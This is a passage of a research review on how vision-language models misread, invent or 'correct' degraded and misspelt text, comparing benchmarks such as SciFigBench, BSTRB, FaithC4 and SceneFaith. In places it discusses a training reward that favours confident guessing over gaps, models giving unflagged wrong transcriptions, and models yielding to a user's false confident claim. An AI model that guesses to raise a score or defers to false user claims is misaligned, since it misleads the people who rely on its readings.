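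Hwang and colleagues conclude from their patching analysis that hallucinations are strongly associated with errors introduced in the vision encoder, which the model can then amplify as it generates text. Patching is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than a correlation. If copying a component's signals changes the answer, the information in those signals affects the answer.

However, this doesn't prove that the component made a mistake. If the digit is completely blurred, no encoder could produce the signals for a 7. Copying those signals from the clear image gives the model the missing digit, so the patch would restore the answer even if the encoder were perfect. Blaming the encoder makes more sense for partly legible text, where the image still contained evidence that a better encoder could have kept.

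Patching the correct digit back in also doesn't explain why the model answered at all. After the encoder has finished, the language model could still write either "10 mg" or "cannot read" from the same poor signals. To study that choice, researchers would need to measure the model's preference for "cannot read" over "10 mg", instead of its preference for "70" over "10".

Hwang and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucinations without changing the vision-language model. They used a language model to filter its answers, which reduced users' exposure to hallucinations by 36 per cent on average and by up to 88 per cent. A filter that withheld every answer would reduce exposure by 100 per cent, so the benefit depends on how many correct answers the filter also removes.

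### Labels that the rest of a figure does or does not imply

Some text is impossible to read but easy to work out. If a chart's vertical axis is marked 0, 10, a smudge and 30, the smudge must be 20. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers, in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*

An OCR program first located all the text in each figure. GPT-4o then proposed two kinds of label to blur: unrecoverable labels, such as the name of one dataset among several, and labels that a reader could still infer from the rest of the figure, such as a number above a bar, which the bar's height and the axis imply. A program blended each chosen label towards grey and blurred it heavily. Human annotators spent about 100 hours confirming or replacing GPT-4o's choices, which left 228 unrecoverable labels and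 215 inferable ones.

The blur removes the letters whether or not the label can be inferred from the rest of the image, so the model has no shapes to misread. A wrong answer about an unrecoverable label is therefore an invention, whereas a wrong answer about the half-visible 7 could also be a misreading. A correct answer about an inferable label is not a grounding error, because the rest of the image supports it.

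The blur does leave one clue, the length of the label. In one figure it hid the words "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that did not appear in the chart. Both phrases are an eight-letter word followed by a seven-letter word. This may be a coincidence, or GPT-5.2 may have picked a phrase that fitted the space.

Oamen and colleagues asked each model a direct question about the blurred label, without mentioning the blur, and separately asked it to describe the whole figure. They used GPT-4o to assess whether each response included an admission that the model could not read something, whether it included a specific answer, and whether that answer was right. The table shows the results for six of the eight models, in per cent.

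| Model | Admits it cannot read an unrecoverable label: question | Same: description | Answers about inferable labels that are right: question | Same: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 59 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 23 | 59 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7 | 3 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 2 | 14 | 41 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5 | 2 | 15 | 35 |

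GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe intact figures almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100, but they behave very differently when a label is missing. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer to 96 per cent of the questions about unrecoverable labels. It also reported a problem in 8 per cent, so at least some of its answers did both, as in "the label is blurred but appears to be X". GPT-5.2 reported problems more often in descriptions, where it could leave the label out, than when answering questions, while Gemini reported them more often when answering questions.

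When the models did answer direct questions, they got 14 to 66 per cent of the inferable labels right, but only 5 to 14 per cent of the unrecoverable ones. This difference suggests that the annotators mostly sorted the labels correctly. The few correct answers about unrecoverable labels could be lucky guesses, or those labels may have been easier to work out than the annotators thought. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted these answers as correct either way.

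GPT-4o both proposed the targets and judged the answers, which is a weakness. Oamen and colleagues compared its judgements with human judgements on a different task, scoring descriptions of figures. Human annotators found made-up content in 30 of 120 descriptions, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those 30. Judging answers about a blurred label should be easier, since the judge is told which label is missing and given its original text, but GPT-4o may still have overlooked some made-up content in the longer descriptions.

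### Filming text while walking away

Tang and Shin get the original and the degraded image from the same video. For their Blurry Scene Text Recognition Benchmark (BSTRB), they recruited people online to film objects with at least ten words on them. Each person started close enough to read the text, then took five to ten steps back. GPT-5 transcribed the close frame, and that transcription became the reference for the distant frames as well. Distance, hand movement and the phone's video compression degraded the text, so software didn't have to add any damage.

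The 244 participants recorded 1,699 videos. Filtering left 1,413, and Tang and Shin took frames at up to six fixed points in each, for a total of 8,398. Tracking software followed the object so that the models received a crop of it instead of the whole scene. Food and drink packaging makes up 31 per cent of the objects, and books, magazines and papers another 19 per cent. For privacy, the instructions excluded prescription bottles and mail, so the dataset mostly lacks the kinds of text where one wrong digit is most dangerous.

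OCR can't measure letters that it can't detect, so Tang and Shin estimated the height of distant text from the size of the object:

text height now = text height in first frame × (object size now ÷ object size in first frame)

Here, an object's size is the square root of its width times its height in pixels. If a cereal box shrinks from 1,000 pixels to 250, letters that were 40 pixels tall are estimated to be about 10. Across the dataset, the median height falls from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last, and half of all frames have text under 20 pixels. Tang and Shin did not check these estimates against heights measured in the distant frames.

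A clear image still needs an accurate transcription. A human annotator reviewed GPT-5's labels for 280 videos and for 277 photographs from an earlier pilot study, and changed 20 per cent of the video labels and 56 per cent of the photo labels. Most of the errors in the photo labels were omissions of dense or non-Latin text, and GPT-5 rarely made text up. The annotator more than tripled the length of 101 photo labels and cut none to less than a third of its original length.

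Even the corrected labels may still contain some errors. Tang and Shin describe the two sets of annotations as independent, but most of the video labels are marked "accepted unchanged" in their records, which suggests that the annotator saw GPT-5's version first and may have missed some of its mistakes. The first frame is also not always the clearest. On one medicine box, the text grew from 18 to 27 pixels as the participant adjusted the camera before walking back.

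**Training on the videos.** Tang and Shin used 6,734 frames with unreviewed labels to train two versions of a model called Hawkeye, based on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested these on 1,331 frames from other videos, with reviewed labels. The main score, bag-of-words F1, ignores word order:

F1 = 2 × matching words ÷ (words in output + words in reference)

Hawkeye 8B scored 0.730 on the whole test set, which includes some photographs. This was about the same as the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B (0.731), GPT-6 Astra (0.719) and Kimi K2.6 (0.718). It beat all three by 4 to 6 percentage points on video frames with text of 20 pixels or less, but on the photographs it scored 0.655 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.773. All models had to answer in one pass, without zooming in.

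The next table compares the two Hawkeye models with the models they came from, on video frames.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL-4B | Hawkeye 4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Hawkeye 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference words read correctly | 57% | 70% | 61% | 70% |
| Reference words missed | 24% | 15% | 24% | 18% |
| Inserted words per reference word | 1.83 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| Outputs stuck in a loop, text up to 20 pixels | 14.3% | 7.2% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
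| Output words not in the reference, text up to 20 pixels, loops excluded | 26.5% | 26.6% | 21.4% | 24.7% |

Inserted words fell mostly because Hawkeye got stuck in fewer repetitive loops, so the drop overstates any reduction in hallucination. When Tang and Shin excluded loops, about a quarter of Hawkeye's words on small text were absent from the reference, a share no lower than before training. These words include both misreadings and inventions.

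In contrast, only 6.3 per cent of GPT-5's words on small text were absent from the reference, but it returned nothing for 14.5 per cent of the frames. The system prompt had told every model to output nothing if no text was legible, so some of those blanks may be correct abstentions. BSTRB can't distinguish these from missed text, because its labels record the text on the object and not what a person could still read in each frame.

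Part of Hawkeye's advantage over its base models may also come from its larger input images. Tang and Shin enlarged Hawkeye's images to three times their width and height but gave the base models the originals. Ge and colleagues found that enlarging an image without adding detail can correct many reading errors, so a fair test of Hawkeye's training would give the base models enlarged images too.

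### Does the training reward guessing?

A video's label covers all of its frames, so the reference for a distant frame can contain words that nobody could read in it. Tang and Shin acknowledge that this "would reward guessing". They used F1 as the reward in the second stage of training, so its formula shows how strong the incentive to guess is.

Suppose a model has transcribed everything it can read and is considering one more word. Adding the word always makes the output one word longer, and with probability p it also adds a match. The expected score rises if

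p > F1 ÷ 2

When the current score is 0.73, a guess is worth making if it has more than a 36.5 per cent chance of being right. On a badly degraded frame where the score is only 0.40, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. The reward therefore encourages guessing most when the image provides the least evidence. A model that has learned that nine in ten prescriptions are for 10 mg would always do better by writing "10 mg" than by leaving a gap.

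The pilot photographs provide indirect evidence that faulty labels affect a model's behaviour. Their automatic labels omitted visible text, averaging 43 words compared with 93 after human correction. When Tang and Shin included these labels in training, the model learned to stop early. Labels containing text that isn't visible in the image could, similarly, plausibly teach a model to continue too long.

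Tang and Shin argue that context makes blurred text readable in practice. "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts", and a reader who ignored this would lose useful evidence. Tang and Shin designed Hawkeye for smart glasses, including those worn by people with visual impairments. A wearer who wants to know what is on a shelf may prefer a probable reading to gaps, particularly if it arrives in under a second. The argument is strongest for headings and standard phrases, which context nearly determines, and weakest for quantities. A benchmark's scoring rule can determine whether such inferences are rewarded, but a training label that doesn't distinguish them from text read from the image doesn't train the model to tell the user which is which.

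Some evidence also suggests that Hawkeye learned to read letters better as well as to guess from context. On computer-generated eye charts with letters of 7 pixels or less, where context should help much less than on packaging, its character accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than the base models'. But this comparison has the same problem with enlarged images. Tang and Shin also measured which part of the image each model attended to most as it wrote each word. For words that OCR could locate in the image, the peak fell on the right word 33 to 37 per cent of the time for Hawkeye and 34 to 41 per cent for the base models, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. Hawkeye therefore seems to use the image about as much as the base models do.

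Their examples show how hard it is to separate reading from recall. On a blurred Dr. Seuss cover, the base model read the title and author, and Hawkeye added "I CAN READ IT ALL BY MYSELF" and "Beginner Books". Both phrases are on the cover, and Hawkeye's attention shifted to the badge that contains them. But they also appear on many other books in that series, so a model that recognised the cover could supply them from memory. Comparing the output with a known original therefore can't rule out recall if the model has memorised the text.

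Another example has no published reference, but the output can be checked by arithmetic. Hawkeye transcribed an entire nutrition panel from a small smart-glasses image, where the base model had stopped after "Calories 200". Hawkeye's transcription lists 35 grams of carbohydrate in a 20-gram serving, which is impossible. The stated fat, carbohydrate and protein add up to 200 calories (4 × 9 + 35 × 4 + 6 × 4), so the serving size is probably the wrong number. The fibre line is also inconsistent, because 5 grams is about 18 per cent of the US daily value, not the 2 per cent that Hawkeye wrote. The transcription includes no warning to the wearer about either line.

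### Artificial and natural damage

These datasets differ in how the damage arises and in what they record about it.

| Dataset | Damage | Source of the original text | Record of what is still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIE-HVQA | A program damages chosen characters | Existing datasets or text added by the researchers | Three classes, for each character |
| SciFigBench | A program blurs one label | The intact figure | Unrecoverable or inferable, for each label |
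| BSTRB | Distance and movement during filming | The close frame | None, only an estimated text height |

Artificial damage makes it easier to find causes because researchers know exactly which characters they changed, can repeat the same damage at several strengths, and know that the rest of the page stayed the same. The clear and damaged images also line up, so each visual token covers the same part of the page in both. Activation patching usually depends on this alignment. In a BSTRB video, the text moves and shrinks between frames, so the signals for a word in the close frame have no exact counterpart in the distant one.

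But controlled damage is not necessarily realistic. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) explicitly do not try to simulate real damage. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions about text-rich images and applies five effects, each at three strengths: blur like that of textured glass, motion blur, elastic distortion, shifted colours and snow. Under the worst condition, the 18 systems they tested kept an average of 83 per cent of their accuracy on material such as documents, receipts and street scenes, but only 68 per cent on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

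Cheng and colleagues chose the five effects from 18 candidates. They rejected pixelation, which reduced accuracy the most, because it made characters unrecognisable and the questions effectively unsolvable. That is sensible for a test of reading, but it removes a condition in which models should abstain. The glass blur they kept reduced accuracy almost as much in the pilot study, with an average relative drop of 44.5 per cent compared with 46.1 for pixelation, so some of the remaining images may be unsolvable too. The benchmark doesn't record which ones, and it prompts models to output only the answer. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from misreadings, inventions or correct abstentions.

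Real photographs also tend to have several kinds of damage at once, and the combined effect is hard to predict. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, Cheng and colleagues found that pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Some other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum.

Sometimes the systems' results show that degraded text is still recoverable. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested text-recognition systems on the script used for Hindi. On clean generated text, the systems were within a few points of each other. Artificial blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.58 to 111.8 per cent but barely changed the error rates of EasyOCR and the Qwen models, so the blurred text was still recoverable. An error rate above 100 per cent also means that DeepSeek-OCR wrote far more text than some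 of the images contained, so confusing similar letters can't be the whole explanation. Failure by every system wouldn't show that the text was unrecoverable, because a person might still be able to read it.

Evidence from filmed text suggests that tests on clean digital images make reading look easier than it is. In Tang and Shin's tests, models needed text about four times as tall on filmed objects as on sharp eye charts. Some of this difference comes from the objects' unusual fonts, curved surfaces and crowded layouts rather than from natural blur. BSTRB's videos would allow a more direct comparison. A researcher could shrink and blur the close frame until its text matched the distant frame's in size and sharpness, then compare the models' errors on the two.

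Artificial damage may also affect whether a model abstains. When a chart is sharp except for one grey, blurred box, a model may recognise that someone has hidden the label. In a photograph taken from too far away, everything is slightly soft and no single word stands out as unreadable. Models that admit uncertainty about the box might not do so for the photograph, so SciFigBench's rates may not apply to blurred prescriptions.

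For many historical documents, no clear version exists to photograph. Gardella and colleagues warn that benchmarks consist mostly of clean scans of modern text, so higher scores may partly reflect better use of language patterns rather than better reading of ambiguous marks. Artificially damaging modern pages would not fully solve this, because their names, spelling and phrasing would still be easier to predict than those in an old archive.

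Natural pairs could also supply the missing record of what is recoverable. Before seeing the close frame of a BSTRB video, annotators could transcribe what they can read in the distant frame and mark the rest as illegible. The close frame would then show which readings were right.

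## Test text that contradicts what a reader would expect

Even when researchers blur a digit on a prescription carefully, some doubt remains about whether a model could have read it. They can avoid much of that doubt by leaving the text sharp and changing what it says. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) edited photographs of a "MOTEL" sign and a "PULL" sign to say "MMOTEL" and "PULLa". The models tested still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

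The extra M is visible, so "MOTEL" is a grounding error that damage to the image can't explain. But the error doesn't prove that the language prior overrode the image, because the vision encoder might have merged the two Ms into one, which would be a misreading. To rule that out, researchers have to show that the model can read comparable text when no familiar word competes with it. Studies of this kind differ mainly in how well they show this.

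### Planted errors on clean pages

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* introduced FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents made from web text in English, Chinese and Korean. A program altered some of the words and printed the pages in sharp 9-point type. The altered text is the reference transcription, so restoring an original word counts as an error. There are three kinds of planted error:

- **Scrambling** shuffles the inner letters of a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". The Chinese pages don't have this version.
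- **Random letters** replace the whole word, giving "xkpmewqi".
- **Look-alikes** replace letters with similar ones, giving "stsndord".

Each kind of planted error changes about 5 per cent of a page's characters. An unaltered copy of each page serves as a control, showing how well the system reads the same print without planted errors. The random letters are another control because, like the codes in the eye exam, they give the system no word to restore from its prior.

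When a system gets an altered word wrong, the scoring program labels the answer "rewritten" if it matches the original word and "close" if it is within two edits of the printed one. If the printed word is "prbolem", the answer "problem" is rewritten, while "prbolcm" is close and looks like an ordinary misreading. Answers that are further off go into two other groups.

The table shows results for scrambled English words. The last column multiplies the other two.

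| System | Scrambled words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restore the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocTR | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
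| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

The paper describes the middle column as the share of altered words that each system rewrote. That can't be right, because olmOCR-2-7B got fewer than 5 per cent of the scrambled words wrong. It restored about one scrambled word in 35, and InternVL3.5-4B restored about one in 21. The two traditional recognisers, DocTR and Tesseract, never restored a word. Gemini 3 Flash didn't either, so not all vision-language models restore words.

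The paper's headline figures, which are much larger, are increases in word error rate. In English they reach 6.9 percentage points for general vision-language models, 3.4 for those built for documents and 0.7 for traditional recognisers. Most of the additional errors fell on words the program had not altered. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.4 per cent on clean pages to 2.9 per cent on scrambled ones. Its overall word error rate rose by 3.3 points, of which restored words account for only about 0.1. The paper suggests that the two kinds of error have a common mechanism, but it doesn't test this.

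The pattern is also less consistent in the other languages. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate did not rise on altered Chinese pages. Tesseract got 40 per cent of Korean words wrong even on clean pages, so it is a poor baseline for Korean.

A smaller experiment isolates rewriting better. The researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word for 4.9 per cent of scrambled words, 6.0 per cent of look-alikes and none of the random-letter strings. Rewriting therefore seems to happen only when the original word is still recognisable.

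The model sometimes gave a different word from the same page, such as "innovation" for an altered "Leonardo". It had probably read a real word in the wrong place, but someone who saw only the transcription might think it had invented the word. The paper attributes such answers to the altered word being unreadable, but completely wrong answers were nearly as common on clean pages (2.8 per cent) as on altered ones (3.8 to 4.0 per cent), so the planted errors can't be the main cause.

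The researchers also compared the model's internal signals for the original and scrambled versions of each word. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of words whose final-layer signals changed least. Partly because the model paid more attention to altered words, the researchers conclude that it detected the change but failed to act on it. However, the signals could also have barely changed because the model never detected the difference. Signals in the final layer, just before the model writes its answer, may also be similar simply because the answer is the same.

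### Meaningful and meaningless text

Liu and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary photographs. They divided the text in OCRBench and in ICDAR 2015, a collection of street scenes, into meaningful and meaningless strings, and found that models had more trouble reading the meaningless ones. This comparison works only if the two groups match in size, lettering and damage. They may not match in existing photographs, where many meaningless strings are fragments of partly covered words.

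TextHalu-Bench contains 1,730 examples from seven public collections. The selection favours isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words, including text from licence plates and industrial parts. Models list the words they see in one task and, in the other, choose between the right text and distractors, such as a look-alike or a word from elsewhere in the image. People scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 45.3.

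The human score shows that nearly all the text is readable, but not why the models failed. The collection includes covered, faint and oddly printed text by design, and the scoring of the models' answers doesn't record whether a wrong answer was a more familiar word. Reading "MMOTEL" as "MNOTEL" lowers a model's score as much as reading it as "MOTEL".

Better evidence comes from inside the models. For wrong answers, Liu and colleagues compared how strongly each layer of the language model favoured the wrong token over the right one. Some intermediate layers favoured the right token more than the final output did, particularly layers that attended more to the text in the image. Mixing a tenth of the signals from the best such layer into the last one raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8. Asking the model to check its answer against the image raised it only to 48.5. For the errors that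 the mixing corrected, the encoder must have captured enough detail to support the right answer.

### A misspelt sign in a suggestive scene

A photograph of a "MMOTEL" sign may also show a car park and numbered doors, which suggest "MOTEL" on their own. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests the effect of such surroundings with SceneFaith, a benchmark of 781 generated images. Each image shows a misspelt word in a scene that suggests the usual spelling, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. A red box marks the word, and the prompt asks for only the text inside it.

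The usual spelling must not appear elsewhere in the image. As a legibility control, a reader who sees only a crop of the word must be able to recover the misspelling. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help with the quality checks, although they also tested it on the benchmark.

An answer is literal if it matches the print, canonical if it matches the usual spelling, and another error if it matches neither. All 15 models rewrote some of the clear words, from 8.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 58.5 per cent for InternVL3-38B. These rates are far higher than FaithC4's, but Cheng and colleagues chose every image to create a conflict, so the rates don't measure how often models rewrite ordinary signs.

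A low rewriting rate also doesn't mean accurate reading. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct both rewrote 19.5 per cent of the words, but GPT-5.5 copied 78 per cent correctly, while Qwen copied only 62 per cent correctly. Gardella and colleagues likewise warn that a recogniser that leaves spelling mistakes uncorrected isn't necessarily more faithful.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of the scene by replacing everything outside the red box with plain grey, leaving the word's pixels unchanged. They also blurred the word, with and without the scene. The table gives the percentage of words that four models rewrote.

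| Model | Clear word, full scene | Clear word, grey surroundings | Moderate blur, full scene | Moderate blur, grey surroundings | Strong blur, full scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 2.4 | 18.4 | 10.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 22.7 | 11.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 45.3 | 20.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 24.3 | 51.5 | 25.6 | 59.7 |

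Greying out the scene cut the rewriting of clear words by 45 to 79 per cent, depending on the model. Most of the eliminated rewrites became correct answers. GPT-5.2, for example, copied 84 per cent of the words correctly, up from 67 per cent, so it could evidently read many of the words it had rewritten.

Masking removes clutter as well as meaning, so Cheng and colleagues also put the same patch of text into two scenes. One scene suggested the usual word, and the other presented the string as an identifier that a reader would copy exactly. Across 150 pairs, 11 models rewrote the text in an average of 11.2 per cent of the suggestive scenes and 6.9 per cent of the others. The difference was 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

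A plain grey background can also affect how a model reads the text. On these patches, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct rewrote 37 per cent of the words against grey, compared with 17 per cent in the suggestive scenes and 7 per cent in the others.

Even without a scene, some words attract rewriting more than others. Cheng and colleagues estimated this pull with DistilGPT2, a small language model that works only with text:

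preference gap = score of usual spelling − score of printed spelling

Each score is the average log-probability that DistilGPT2 gives the string after four neutral phrases. Models rewrote 20 per cent of the words in the fifth of the images with the smallest gap and 38 per cent in the fifth with the largest. After controlling for the gap, how common the usual spelling was made no clear difference. The evidence-and-prior model predicts this, because only the ratio between the candidates matters. The correlation is modest, at 0.26, and DistilGPT2's probabilities are only a proxy for those of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

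FaithC4 and SceneFaith report seemingly conflicting results for long words. In FaithC4, Qwen3-VL-4B never restored a scrambled word of eight letters or more, whereas the models in SceneFaith rewrote 45 per cent of words with at least ten characters and only 14 per cent of those with four or five. This is probably because scrambling moves more letters in a long word, while SceneFaith usually changes only one or two, and a long word with one wrong letter still looks very much like the original.

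Requiring several models to agree doesn't remove these errors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 images, and 16 of those answers were the usual spelling instead of the printed one. When Cheng and colleagues required Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking to agree as well, they lost 165 correct answers and all 16 errors remained.

### Changing the prior and the evidence separately

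*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) consists of yes-or-no questions about objects in 124 generated scenes. Each scene contains one out-of-place object and lacks another that people would expect to see, because the researchers edited it out. They strengthen the misleading expectation in steps and, separately, make the visual evidence easier to use.

In the prior series, the image stays the same. The first prompt asks whether the object is there, and the next three add a false claim with growing confidence ("I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain"). In the evidence series, the neutral question stays the same, but the view narrows from the whole scene to the out-of-place object with its neighbours, and then to a crop of that object.

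Each series has its own measure, out of 100. The first formula uses the percentage of cases in which the model denies that the object is there:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − (denials with neighbours + denials in crop) ÷ 2

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − (A + B) ÷ 2)

A is the area under the curve of the model's error rate for the out-of-place object across the four prompts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. B is the same measure for the missing object.

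| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

GPT-5.2 and the older open model InstructBLIP recognise objects in close-up about equally well, but a misleading prompt affects them very differently. Ordinary accuracy would show that GPT-5.2 is better, but not why.

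Both scores reflect more than the abilities they are named for. PerceptionAbility penalizes only denials of objects that are present, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100. PriorRobust includes errors on the neutral prompt, so a model also loses points when it can't find the object in the full scene. A model that gives in to "I am certain" may be deferring to the user rather than expecting a typical scene.

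Wang and colleagues also tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of the four prompts and three views. Closer views reduced errors by roughly the same amount at every level of false claim, except where one model's errors were already near the maximum. This suggests that the view and the false claim affect errors largely independently, at least for those models and objects.

For text, the out-of-place object could become an unexpected letter, as in "MMOTEL", and the missing object an expected letter that isn't there, as in "MTEL". A researcher would keep each photograph fixed while the prompt claimed with growing confidence that the sign says "MOTEL". With a neutral prompt, the researcher would then crop the photograph to the sign and finally to the word. Some changes to the measures would help:

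- The perception measure should be the share of crops that the model copies exactly, with normal "MOTEL" signs included so that a habit of reporting odd spellings doesn't earn points.
- The prior measure should be the increase in "MOTEL" answers over the neutral prompt, which removes errors that were there anyway.
- Answers such as "MNOTEL" need a category of their own, because text allows many more wrong answers than "yes" or "no".

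Words with an extra letter would probably give different results from words with a missing letter. In SceneFaith, models restored the usual spelling for 33 per cent of words with a doubled letter, but only 18 per cent of words with a letter missing. The prior and the evidence may also be harder to separate in text. Moderate blur raised GPT-5.2's rewriting by 16 points with the full scene and by 10 points with grey surroundings, so the scene had more influence when the letters were blurred.

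### When the changed letter is hard to see

The doubled M may be hard to notice, and less visible changes lead to more rewriting. The table groups SceneFaith's clear images by kind of change, using "motel" as the example.

| Change | Illustration | Images | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| l and i exchanged | motei | 31 | 60% |
| Other look-alike letter | motcl | 120 | 37% |
| Letter doubled | mmotel | 149 | 33% |
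| Letter missing | mtel | 172 | 18% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | mtoel | 141 | 16% |
| Letter that looks different | mokel | 45 | 12% |

If a model mistakes the "i" in "motei" for an "l", it produces the usual spelling without relying on a prior. An earlier, English-only version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* reports that Tesseract, which relies little on language, restored the original word in about 15 per cent of its errors on look-alike substitutions, but in almost none of its errors on scrambled or random words. Those restorations are probably misreadings that happened to undo the change. Qwen3-VL-235B restored the original word in 74 to 80 per cent of its errors, so chance reversals don't explain most of its restorations.

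The experiments that keep the pixels fixed give stronger evidence. If GPT-5.2 reads a word correctly against grey but not in its scene, the letters were visible enough to read. Errors that remain when the scene is masked are harder to interpret, because they could come from a preference for familiar words or from failing to see the change to the text.

A model's written reasoning occasionally shows that it read a misspelling correctly before changing it. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking wrote down "uher", questioned it and then answered "usher", whereas the version that doesn't reason first answered "uher". But only seven of the roughly 900 rewrites by Qwen's reasoning models came with text that contained both spellings. In the other cases, the models might have read the misspelling and changed it without writing it down, or they might never have seen it.

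In studies of single letters, therefore, not every "MOTEL" should count as a hallucination. Results on letters that look clearly different, or on identical pixels in different scenes, are more reliable evidence that the model's prior overrode the image.

### Correcting and transcribing

If a sign reads "MMOTEL", transcribing it means reporting those letters, and correcting it means reporting "MOTEL", which its maker probably meant. Both are useful, and a traveller who needs a bed for the night may be happy with "MOTEL". But if the model corrects the text when the user asked for a transcription, the user can't tell from the output that the sign was different. If the business really is called Mmotel, the traveller may fail to find it online.

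Some of the rewriting in FaithC4 could come from an unclear prompt, since the standard one asks models to extract the text and doesn't mention errors. The researchers told two Qwen models that the page might contain typos and that they should copy everything exactly. This reduced the rise in word error rate by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of error. It also slightly raised word error rates on clean pages, from 0.29 to 0.66 per cent for Qwen3-VL-4B.

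Researchers can also test correction openly. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) presented the first version of a benchmark for it, and *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current one. The current version has 1,229 real photographs of Chinese and English text, some with mistakes such as "SEAL" for "SALE" on cardboard attached to a bicycle. The model has to find and correct each wrong word, or recognise that the image has no errors.

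Here the scene is legitimate evidence, because a reader cannot tell from the word "SEAL" alone that it is a mistake. In a sample of 100 faulty images, people fixed every error in 82 images, while the best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 57.

A model that silently reads "SEAL" as "SALE" will also do badly at this task, since it finds nothing to correct. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the models had trouble reading the text accurately and so often made correction errors. Some small models instead reported errors that weren't there. Fewer than half of the images in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported an error had one. Good correction therefore starts with a faithful transcription, and a user who has both the transcription and the correction can decide which to trust.

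### From clear text to blurred text

All 15 models tested in SceneFaith rewrote more words under moderate blur than on clear images, by about 11 percentage points on average. A model's rate on clear images predicts its rank under blur fairly well (the rank correlation is about 0.93), but it predicts the size of the change less well. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct rewrote clear words at the same rate, but under moderate blur GPT-5.5 rewrote 40 per cent and Qwen only 27 per cent.

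Strong blur even changes how the models rank. Of the four models in that test, Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote the fewest words when the text was clear, but under strong blur its rate rose sixfold, to 55 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate. A model that copies clear text well can apparently still substitute likely words when the letters are blurred.

Blurring also makes rewriting harder to interpret, because the model may not have been able to see the misspelling. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully check whether the blurred words were still readable. If nobody could see the second M, "MOTEL" would be a guess rather than an override of visible text. That guess would usually be right outside the benchmark, because most signs are spelt correctly, but it would be wrong in SceneFaith, where every sign has a misspelling.

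FaithC4 offers some evidence that systems that have trouble with strange strings on clean artificial pages also have trouble with them in real documents. The researchers asked 12 systems to find product codes in 150 documents from a company's compliance work. Systems whose error rates had risen most on random letters tended to find fewer codes correctly, with a rank correlation of −0.76. The test doesn't show whether systems also rewrite unusual spellings in real documents, because product codes have no usual spelling to restore.

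None of these text benchmarks tests whether a model replaces a printed dose with the usual one, the error of this kind that matters most on a prescription. FaithC4's program leaves numbers unchanged, and SceneFaith uses digits mainly as substitutes for letters, such as a 0 for an "o". A closer test would print "70 mg" clearly beside the name of a drug that doctors usually prescribe at 10 mg, and print the same dose beside a drug for which 70 mg is normal. If a model read only the second correctly, the drug's name would be the likely cause of the error. Blurring both images equally, in steps, would then show how soon the model starts reporting the usual dose as the digits become harder to read.

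## Scoring answers, blanks and marked guesses

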